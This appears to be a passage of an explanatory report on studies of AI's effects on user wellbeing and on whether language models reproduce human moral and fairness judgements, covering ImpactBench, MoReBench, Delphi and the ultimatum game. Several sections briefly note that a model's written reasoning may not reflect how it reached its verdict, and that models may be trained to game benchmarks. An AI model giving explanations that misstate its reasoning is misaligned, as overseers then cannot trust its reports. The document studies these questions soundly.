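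Only the capabilities score changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Changes in their use of Claude didn't explain this drop, and many young people start a course or a job in September. Without a comparison group of people who don't use Claude, nobody can tell whether other young adults also felt less capable by then. Anthropic is preparing a study that includes such a group.

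The capabilities questions may also mean something different to people who rely on AI. Participants who said they had lost a skill did not rate their capabilities lower, although they did rate their relationships lower. Anthropic's researchers suggest that many people now count what they can do with AI's help among their capabilities. If so, a programmer could forget how to write code unaided and still give herself the same capabilities score.

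Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language report, lists further limits that the company acknowledges. Anthropic paid volunteers, many of them heavy or paying users, and wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28 per cent of participants completed the follow-up, and those who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. If people cut down because Claude was making their lives worse, the second survey would have missed some of them. The company also studied its own product without external review. Finding no relation between use and wellbeing suits Anthropic commercially, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

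### Why the results need not conflict

Two weeks without AI made people less lonely, but the amount people used Claude was unrelated to their wellbeing, and using Character.AI for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing. These findings seem inconsistent, but the first two come from different comparisons. The deactivation trial compared little or no use with ordinary use, whereas everyone in Anthropic's survey was a user. If asking a chatbot for small favours replaces conversations with other people, most of the loss could come from having the habit at all, and an extra hour a day might add little.

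The details of the trial support this reading. The benefit of stopping didn't depend on how much people had used AI each day, but it was larger for people whose ChatGPT accounts were older. Anthropic found no relation between wellbeing and how long people had been users, but this doesn't contradict the trial, because long-standing users can be as satisfied as new ones and still have more to gain from a break.

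The studies also measured different things. The trial found an effect on loneliness but none on general wellbeing, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding on life satisfaction. Anthropic also asked about relationships, though, and found no link with amount of use there either. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations could easily disappear in a survey where sociable and solitary people choose how much to use AI for many different reasons.

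Users of Character.AI often want company from a chatbot, but only about 3 per cent of the conversation topics collected in the trial concerned relationships or personal reflection. De Freitas and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. However, a companion may relieve loneliness for an evening and still increase it over a year. A long trial with Character.AI users, some of them assigned to stop using it, would show whether the relief lasts.

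### Benchmarks that score conversations

Outcome studies take months, and a company may have replaced the model before the results come out. Benchmarks are much faster because they test the model's behaviour without tracking what happens to users. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out that most safety benchmarks look for failures such as lies, toxic language or help with violence. A model could pass them all and do nothing for its users' health, relationships or sense of purpose.

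Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, try to score both harm and benefit. The project, led from the MIT Media Lab, produces a score in five steps:

1. The team turns findings from research and criteria from 26 existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing something a chatbot might do. Guiding a student's reasoning towards her own solution counts as good, for example, and doing the task for her without any teaching counts as bad.
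2. It creates scenarios for each metric, with a teenage version and an adult one.
3. A language model plays the user and has a six-turn conversation with the model under test.
4. Another language model acts as judge and decides whether the good behaviour was present or the bad behaviour absent.
5. The team combines these verdicts into scores for each model and area of life.

The tests covered ten models in 48,540 conversations, or three for each combination of metric, model and age group. The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 per cent. The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the models, so these aren't the rates to expect in everyday use.

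Human experts checked some of the verdicts, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of cases. Two judges who each said yes at random half the time would agree in 50 per cent of cases, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Here it is (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.67, meaning that agreement was two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

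If the experts are right and the judge is wrong equally often in both directions, its errors shrink the differences between models' scores but keep the models in the same order. A model that behaves well 70 per cent of the time would score 0.7 × 0.833 + 0.3 × 0.167, or about 63 per cent, and one that behaves well 60 per cent of the time would score about 57 per cent. The order could change if the judge's errors favoured a particular style, for example by counting a warm tone as real support.

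Agreement with experts shows that the judge recognises the behaviours in a transcript, but not whether those behaviours make people's lives better. ImpactBench is in effect an objective list, and whether some items on it benefit a person depends on the user. A tired parent who asks for a finished letter to the school may be better off with the letter than with a lesson in writing one. The total score also depends on how many metrics cover each part of life, and the team tested how much the rankings changed under other weightings.

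Simulated users have limits too. A language model playing a lonely teenager has no friends to neglect and no life afterwards that could get better or worse, and six turns are too few to show a habit forming over weeks. The deactivation trial points to a harder problem, which is that the harm may come from what a conversation replaces. If a man asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a good one, any judge would approve of the conversation, but the transcript wouldn't show that he would otherwise have rung his mother for it.

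Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that evaluations of this kind should ultimately connect a model's behaviour to validated human outcomes. Researchers could assign users at random to models with different scores, then measure their wellbeing months later. But ten models would give only ten data points, so the correlation between score and wellbeing would have to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual 5 per cent test. The models would also differ in speed, accuracy and much else. A better test would compare two versions of one model that differed only in the behaviours ImpactBench scores. If users of the higher-scoring version did better on a measure chosen in advance, and another team found the same, the benchmark would be a useful early guide to wellbeing. Because of Goodhart's law, researchers would have to repeat the check after developers began training models to score well on the benchmark.

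### Judging a claim about wellbeing

Suppose a company says that its companion app makes people 20 per cent less lonely. A reader can examine the claim in this order:

1. **Find the measure.** Loneliness is one part of welfare, so the claim says nothing yet about mood or life satisfaction. If the company inferred loneliness from time spent on the app, it hasn't measured it.
2. **Convert the percentage into points.** A fall from 50 to 40 on a scale from 20 to 80 is 20 per cent. If the same scale ran from 0 to 60, the fall would be from 30 to 20, or 33 per cent. Ten points is the fact to keep, with its margin of error.
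3. **Find the comparison.** If the company compared users only with themselves at sign-up, subtract what similar people gained without the app. If nobody measured that, the effect of the app is unknown.
4. **Count the people at the start and at the end.** If 1,000 people began and 300 finished, look for what is known about the other 700, and whether more of them left one group than the other.
5. **Check the dates.** A survey taken straight after a conversation can't support a claim about the following year.
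6. **Look for the results the company didn't advertise.** A preregistration shows which outcomes the researchers planned to test. Check who paid for the study and whether outsiders can see the data.
7. **If the evidence is a benchmark score, ask for a study of real users.** It should show that people assigned to higher-scoring systems did better afterwards.
8. **Rewrite the claim so that it fits the evidence.** The company's might become: "The 300 people who were still using the app after a month were ten points less lonely than when they signed up."

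## Reproducing moral judgement and testing the result

Researchers can test whether a system raises welfare by measuring its users' wellbeing, but to test whether it reproduces human moral judgement, they have to compare its judgements with people's. The designer first has to decide which judgements to copy, because people disagree with one another and often don't do what they call right.

### Which judgements to copy

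If 60 people out of 100 think an act is wrong and 40 think it is fine, a system that always answers "wrong" matches the majority but disagrees with 40 people. A designer could have it answer "wrong" 60 per cent of the time. That would reproduce the spread of opinion, but the answer any one user gets would depend on chance. Copying the judgements of philosophers, or of the people a decision affects, might produce different answers.

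The designer also has to choose whether to reproduce people's principles or their behaviour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six language models on stories about someone who witnesses a crime. The stories varied in how serious the crime was and how well the witness knew the culprit. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. In the typical case, each model answered more than 90 per cent of the time that reporting was right. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions about people.

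When a witness's best friend had committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right, but that people often wouldn't because of loyalty. The researchers see this gap between the right action and the predicted one as a possible source of bad advice. However, it isn't obvious which of the two a system should copy. Loyalty may be a weakness that stops people from doing what they know is right, or it may be part of their moral judgement that asking what is "right" doesn't capture.

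### Four accounts of how people judge

Psychologists often study moral judgement with stories about runaway trolleys. In one story, a bystander can divert a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

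Joshua Greene's dual-process account explains the difference by two kinds of thinking. The idea of pushing someone triggers a fast emotional reaction against it. Diverting a trolley triggers a much weaker reaction, so slower reasoning about costs and benefits decides the matter. In *A moral Turing test*, researchers put Greene's dilemmas to 30 people and two early OpenAI models, and report that the models reproduced the difference between personal and impersonal harm. The models had presumably learned the pattern from text, so it is no evidence that they had an emotional reaction. (Whether moral judgement needs feeling is a question about empathy.)

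The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgement to grammar. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks they also apply moral rules unconsciously. In his account, the mind first works out the structure of an act, including what the person intended and what was only a side effect. It then applies rules such as a ban on using harm to someone as a means. Pushing the man off the footbridge uses him to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if nobody were on the side track.

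These accounts make different predictions if the man falls through a trapdoor that a bystander opens with a switch. Greene would expect more people to approve because nobody pushes the man. Mikhail's rule still forbids it because the man is used as a means. More people do approve of the trapdoor than of the push. But people also distinguish means from side effects in stories where nobody touches anyone, as Mikhail would expect, so neither account seems complete.

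Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In his moral foundations theory, the intuitions concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Someone may condemn a woman for cleaning her bathroom with an old flag even though she does it in private and harms nobody. People give these foundations different weights, and in the United States conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. So a designer who accepts the theory still has to choose whose weights to copy. (People's sense of fairness has a large experimental literature of its own.)

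Sydney Levine and her co-authors have developed contractualist accounts, on which people judge an act by asking what those affected would agree to. Bargaining over every decision would take too long, so people rely on shortcuts, such as following a rule or asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In one of their studies, people judged a fisherman who wanted to use a powerful new hook. Suppose a lake can survive three people using the hook, but only he uses it. His using it seems acceptable if two others would like one but wrong if twenty would, although he catches the same number of fish in both cases. People's judgements did depend on how many others were interested.

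A machine could learn the right verdict on a thousand ordinary cases without learning which details would change people's verdicts. To test whether it has learned this, researchers have to change the details of the cases and check whether its verdicts change when people's do.

### Verdicts, reasons and competence

Suppose people think that Leah was wrong to read her sister's diary, and a machine gives the same verdict. This supports the modest claim that the machine agrees with people about this case. To show that it responds to the same reasons, researchers would need to test further cases. The machine should change its verdict if the sister had asked Leah to read the diary, but not if the diary's cover were a different colour. To have the same competence as people, it would have to recognise and weigh such considerations reliably, including in unfamiliar situations where nobody has pointed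 them out.

Much of the evidence concerns verdicts or how good the answers seem. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists the focus on predicting verdicts among the main shortcomings of existing tests, and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) makes a similar case. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. The participants found GPT-4's more rational and trustworthy. That is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote persuasive explanations, but a system could write persuasive explanations that don't describe how it reached its verdicts.

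### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied at random in nine respects, including the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

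The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a group's chance of being spared. If visitors spared a group of children 70 per cent of the time and an otherwise similar group of old people 20 per cent of the time, the effect of youth would be 50 percentage points. The strongest preferences in the real data were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian countries.

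The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so the large number of decisions doesn't make the sample representative. The forced choice is a more serious problem. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat two groups equally, most chose that option for features such as age and sex. A designer who copied the original data would therefore have built a car that favours the young, partly because the website didn't offer equal treatment as an option.

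Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models. The models broadly shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives, but were more uncompromising. This finding may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings of this kind don't hold.

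### Delphi

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model built to give moral verdicts. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. A user typed in an act and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "It's rude". Crowd workers accepted up to 92 per cent of its answers to test cases.

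A figure like this depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. If 90 of 100 cases are easy and a system gets them all right, it needs only two correct answers on the ten hard ones to reach 92 per cent. Members of the public soon found cases that Delphi got badly wrong. For example, it approved of genocide if the user added that this would make everybody happy. The added phrase, which usually makes an act more acceptable, had outweighed the fact that the act was genocide.

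Zeerak Talat and other critics objected to the project itself. Delphi was trained on particular crowd workers' opinions, but its answers were worded as moral truths, so a user who read "It's wrong" might not realise that this was a prediction of what a group of Americans thought. Delphi's creators called its ethics descriptive and warned against relying on it for advice. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), Delphi's creators later reported that it outperformed GPT-4 but had inherited biases from its training data. They recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

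### What a correlation leaves out

Researchers often report agreement between people and models as a correlation. Suppose people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is best, and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7. Both sets average 4. The human ratings differ from that average by −2, 0 and 2, and the model's by −3, 0 and 3. The products of the paired differences add up to 6 + 0 + 6 = 12. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(8 × 18) = 12. It is therefore 1, the highest possible.

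Yet the model rates the best act higher than people do and the worst act lower. Each of its ratings equals one and a half times the human rating, minus 2. An app that blocked every act rated below 2 would block one of the three acts if it used the model's ratings, and none if it used the human ratings. A second model that rated the acts 3, 5 and 7 would also have a correlation of 1, even though each rating would be a point too high. Researchers can catch both problems by also reporting the average absolute difference from the human ratings, which is about 0.67 points for the first model and 1 point for the second.

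Something similar happens with real models. Schröder's team cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. The team changed a few words in each of 30 of these scenarios so that the meaning changed greatly. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". They then analysed the answers of 374 people, who rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 to 4.

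| | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |

On the original scenarios, the four models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99, even though GPT-4o-mini's ratings were usually more extreme. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points per scenario, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. A model that had learned to respond to the reasons in these scenarios would not have rated shaving someone as if it were an insult.

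The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and some of the new scenarios were bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. Newer models would probably do better on these items. The method is still good, because it shows how two systems can agree almost perfectly on familiar cases without responding to the same facts.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models have this bias more strongly than people do. The study compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of others, and they usually favoured inaction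 when a moral rule conflicted with good consequences.

In many dilemmas the question is whether to act, so a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues separated the two tendencies in a preregistered study (490 participants, according to the preprint) by also asking the question the other way round. The preference for inaction remained, but every model except GPT-4o, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call.

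Suppose a model says "yes" to leaving 30 per cent of the time and "yes" to staying 40 per cent of the time. It then chooses to leave in 30 per cent of answers to one question and 60 per cent of answers to the other. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) offers a formula for separating the moral choice from the effect of the question:

P = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s)

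Here P is the probability of choosing an act, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The moral lean is θ, the effect of the wording is m, and s controls how decisively the model answers. For the model with the roommate, θ ÷ s is about −0.22 and m ÷ s is about 0.63. Without the effect of the wording, it would leave the call about 44 per cent of the time, so it leans slightly towards staying. The wording has almost three times as much influence as the moral lean.

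On this reading, the bias towards "no" is a flaw in the test more than in the model's morals, and researchers can remove it by asking each question both ways. But a user asks only once, so someone who asks a chatbot "Should I stay?" may get different advice from someone who asks "Should I go?", whichever option the model would otherwise favour. Cheung and her co-authors traced both biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to reduce them.

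### Irrelevant and relevant changes

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added morally irrelevant details to moral questions. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, a third of each pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then decide whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers compared the probability of the choice that follows a common moral rule with the probability of the choice that breaks it. They excluded other answers, so if a model gives these two choices probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, its probability of following the rule is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

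Unpleasant passages reduced this probability in every model. The largest average drop, more than 30 percentage points, was for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, in cases where the right choice was clear. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered that model's score. The largest drop relative to a neutral passage was only a little over 10 points, so adding any text at all may account for much of the 30-point drop. GPT-4.1 was much steadier, and many of its shifts were not statistically significant.

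Shaw's team got the idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics doubt some of these experiments, but if the results are right, a model that becomes harsher after reading about rubbish reproduces human judgement more faithfully than one that ignores it. A designer probably doesn't want a model to be swayed in this way. People who learn that a smell affected their verdict usually regard it as a mistake, so the designer could instead copy the judgements people stand by once they know what influenced them. Informed-desire accounts of welfare treat desires in the same way.

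Other changes to a story should affect the verdict, or at least do affect people's verdicts. Someone who would never smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for her own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas. One spelled out the good that breaking a rule would do, another described the suffering it would relieve, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more likely to favour breaking the rule, most often by 5 to 15 percentage points.

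They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's willingness to break the rule rose most when doing so would help someone close to them, by 12.2 points, and least when the story spelled out the benefits, by 8.3 points. Most models showed the opposite pattern, responding most to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether it would respond to the changes as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the same verdict as people (for the rule, against it or undecided) in only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its responses to emotional details were among the most human.

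The survey is too small to settle which kind of context affects people's judgements most. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, so if the four versions were equally common, about 33 people answered each. The sampling error in one dilemma's shift would then be about √(0.25 ÷ 33 + 0.25 ÷ 33), or 12 points, which is as large as the biggest average shift. Averaging over 20 dilemmas reduces the error to nearly 3 points, so the 3.9-point gap between the effects of closeness and benefits could easily be chance. The evidence that people respond to context at all is much better.

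A model's verdicts also change when somebody argues with it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to rate 78 dilemmas from 1 to 7, then gave them arguments for other ratings. When the proposed rating was on the opposite side of the scale but only one or two steps away, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it. When it was four or more steps away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent of the way. People also tend to accept views near their own and reject distant ones. The result doesn't show whether the models moved for good reasons, because Wang and Koch deliberately chose dilemmas without a correct answer.

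### MoReBench

A test can examine a model's reasoning directly instead of inferring it from changes in its verdicts. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about them. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to act itself. The team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write at least 20 criteria for each case. One criterion might require the answer to mention a patient's privacy, and another to explain how privacy weighs against the risk to someone else. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to 3 for an essential point, and a second expert reviewed each list.

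A language model then judges which criteria each answer meets. The criteria don't favour either choice in a dilemma. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, the two sides' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference easily explained by chance.

The team applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering, or to a summary of that reasoning if the company kept the full text private. On average, the models satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about integrating different considerations logically. (The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent for logic, but 47.9 is the average of the figures for individual models.) Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9 per cent of the criteria on logic, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, satisfied 65.1 per cent. Scores had almost no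 relation to performance in mathematics or coding.

The benchmark also includes 150 cases that test whether models can reason within a particular moral theory. The models did best with Kant's ethics (65.9 per cent) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8 per cent). They scored lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0 per cent) and David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7 per cent), which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people.

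Chiu and colleagues concluded that progress in technical reasoning had not fully carried over to moral reasoning. However, the scores partly reflect length. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, probably because they write out more of their steps and so cover more of the scoring criteria. The expert philosophers' own high-quality arguments also missed many of the criteria and scored well below the maximum of 1.

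### The reply to MoReBench

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are because it scores their answers against experts' lists of criteria, and nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. They therefore asked the models to write lists of criteria too. On a sample of 100 cases, lists by three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the experts' lists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9.

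This is a fairer comparison, and it shows that the models can identify most of the considerations that experts think matter. But very small models did almost as well. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all four small models captured more than 81 per cent. It is more likely that writing a list is easy than that small models are nearly as good at moral reasoning as the best ones, because the small models' ordinary answers scored only 53.5 to 58.4.

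Zhu and Lazar also report that in 100 cases they selected because the human lists seemed to have the most unique points, the models' lists still contained 2.26 times as many. Many of the extra points were about how to reason or present an answer, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. The totals are close if we count only consequences, duties and the obligations of particular roles, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for people. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers could dispute whether the other points are moral considerations.

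Zhu and Lazar's last argument is that the human experts' criteria were too demanding. The experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many of theirs required a particular wording or combined several points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria to make them more general, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models can both find and weigh considerations.

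That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Almost any test becomes easier when its criteria become more general, and language models decided which criteria were too specific. The more demanding criteria may also have tested whether an answer weighed considerations, since some combined criteria required it both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2, so the revised test hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

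A man has promised to help his brother move house, but his neighbour needs a lift to hospital. One adviser gives the promise a weight of 2 and the neighbour's pain a weight of 5, and tells him to drive to the hospital. Another reverses the weights and tells him to keep his promise. Both advisers list the same considerations, so they would get the same score for coverage, but most people would think the second had judged badly. Zhu and Lazar accept that the current method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons. Their reply greatly weakens the claim that models miss relevant considerations, but it doesn't show how well models weigh them.

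### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes two things that a moral test could measure. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam can perform well without being competent, and will probably fail when the questions change.

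The distinction matters because nobody can test a system on every case it will be used for. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of an AI system that helps decide who receives an organ transplant. A good test record is a reason to trust the system with new patients if it ranks them by medical need and expected benefit, but a much weaker one if it has picked up a pattern that happened to match the doctors' decisions in the test cases.

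It is difficult to show that a model relied on particular considerations, because its written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In MoReBench, models with better reasoning also tended to give better final answers when Chiu and colleagues corrected for length, but the correlation was only 0.47 and not statistically significant. If Haidt is right, people would also have trouble meeting this standard, because they often reach a verdict first and find the reasons later, but we don't conclude that they lack moral competence. A fairer test for both models and people would be whether their verdicts change when the relevant facts do.

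Haas and her co-authors recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the transplant system, a hospital could prepare 300 pairs of patients. In 150 pairs, the patients would differ only in something irrelevant, such as their favourite sport, and the system should give both the same priority. In the other 150, they would differ in something relevant, such as how long each could survive without the operation, and doctors would agree in advance which patient should come first. A system that gave every patient the same priority would pass all the tests in the first group and fail all those in the second. One that reacted to every detail would fail the first group but might pass much of the second.

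## Reproducing the sense of fairness

A fairness intuition is an unreflective judgement that a division or procedure is fair or unfair. Economists have studied these intuitions in experiments with real money since the early 1980s, so a designer who wants a machine to reproduce them can start with what people do as well as what they say.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say £10, with a stranger, called the responder. If the responder rejects the split, neither player gets anything. Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment in 1982. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer the smallest coin. In most experiments with students in rich countries, proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent on average, and responders reject about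 half of the offers below 20 per cent.

Behaviour in the ultimatum game varies between societies. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 small-scale societies, where the average offer ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, although most offers were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family. A machine that had learned fairness from students would therefore classify an ordinary Machiguenga offer as unfair.

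### Inequity aversion

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for this behaviour. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the value of the outcome to the first player is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much she dislikes having less than the other player, and β how much she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and below 1. Someone with a β above 1 would burn a pound of her own money to reduce her lead by a pound.

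Suppose the proposer offers £2 out of £10 and keeps £8. The responder is £6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her. Rejecting is worth 0, because both players then have nothing. She therefore rejects the offer if α is greater than 1/3.

When a proposer is ahead, each extra pound she offers costs her a pound but reduces her lead by two, so she gains 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, this is positive and she offers half. With β at 0.6, offering £2 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 to her, and offering £5 is worth 5. With β at 0.4, offering £2 is worth 5.6, so she would rather keep £8 if she were sure the responder would accept.

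A responder with an α of 1 accepts an offer of z only if z is at least 10 − 2z, or about £3.33, so even a selfish proposer who knows this will offer a third of the money. Generous offers may therefore come from fear of rejection as well as from dislike of being ahead. Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the other player can't reject the offer. People give less in that game, but many still give something.

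### Intentions and procedures

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only the final amounts matter. In 2003, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this by changing what else the proposer could have offered. In each version, the proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2. When the proposer could have chosen an equal split instead, 44 per cent of responders rejected the 8–2 offer. When the only alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10, just 9 per cent rejected it.

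The formula predicts the same rejection rate in both versions, because in each the responder chooses between an 8–2 split and nothing for either player. People apparently also responded to what the offer showed about the proposer. When the proposer had no alternative to 8–2, so the offer showed nothing about her, 18 per cent of responders still rejected it. Some people therefore seem to dislike the unequal outcome itself, as Fehr and Schmidt thought.

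The formula also leaves out procedure. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept lower offers from a random device than from a person who stands to gain. If two equally ill patients need the only available kidney, most people would think a lottery fairer than letting the surgeon choose his friend, even if the friend would get the kidney either way. The formula also doesn't account for who earned the money, who needs it, or whether anyone promised to share it. A machine would need all of this information to reproduce people's reactions to an ordinary dispute.

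### Punishment by language models

Players in the ultimatum game have money at stake, whereas a system that divides things among other people is more like a bystander. Economists study how bystanders respond to unfairness with third-party punishment games. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models in such a game. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them proposes a split, from 15–15 to 20–10 in his own favour. An observer with 10 points of her own can accept the split or give up some of her points to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. The number she has to give up varies between 0 and 9 from round to round.

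Inequity aversion can predict that an observer will punish a proposer who has done nothing wrong, simply because he is richer than she is. In the three-player version of the formula, each person averages the gaps between herself and the other two. Suppose punishing is free, α is 1, β is 0.2 and the observer has 10 points. If she leaves an equal split alone, she is 5 points behind both players, so the outcome is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her. If she punishes the proposer, she is 5 behind one player and 10 ahead of the other, so the outcome is worth 10 − 5 ÷ 2 − 0.2 × 10 ÷ 2 = 6.5, and she prefers to punish. To explain why bystanders punish, a model has to include the idea that one player has wronged another.

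The first study involved 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four language models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time given one participant's age, gender and psychological traits. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. They behaved as if any unequal split deserved punishment.

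The models also gave less weight to the price than people did. When Liu and colleagues used the split, the price and the players' reported feelings to predict each decision, the price accounted for 31 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 11 to 28 per cent for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the other two but still less sensitive to price.

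The models' points were worth nothing, and the human participants' points were worth only 0.01 yuan each, so even the most expensive punishment cost a person about one US cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people and models treat a stated cost than of what either would sacrifice. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Designers should still test whether a system treats a 16–14 split like a 20–10 one, because a system that does would be a bad judge of most real disputes, where some inequality is normal and enforcing equality has drawbacks.

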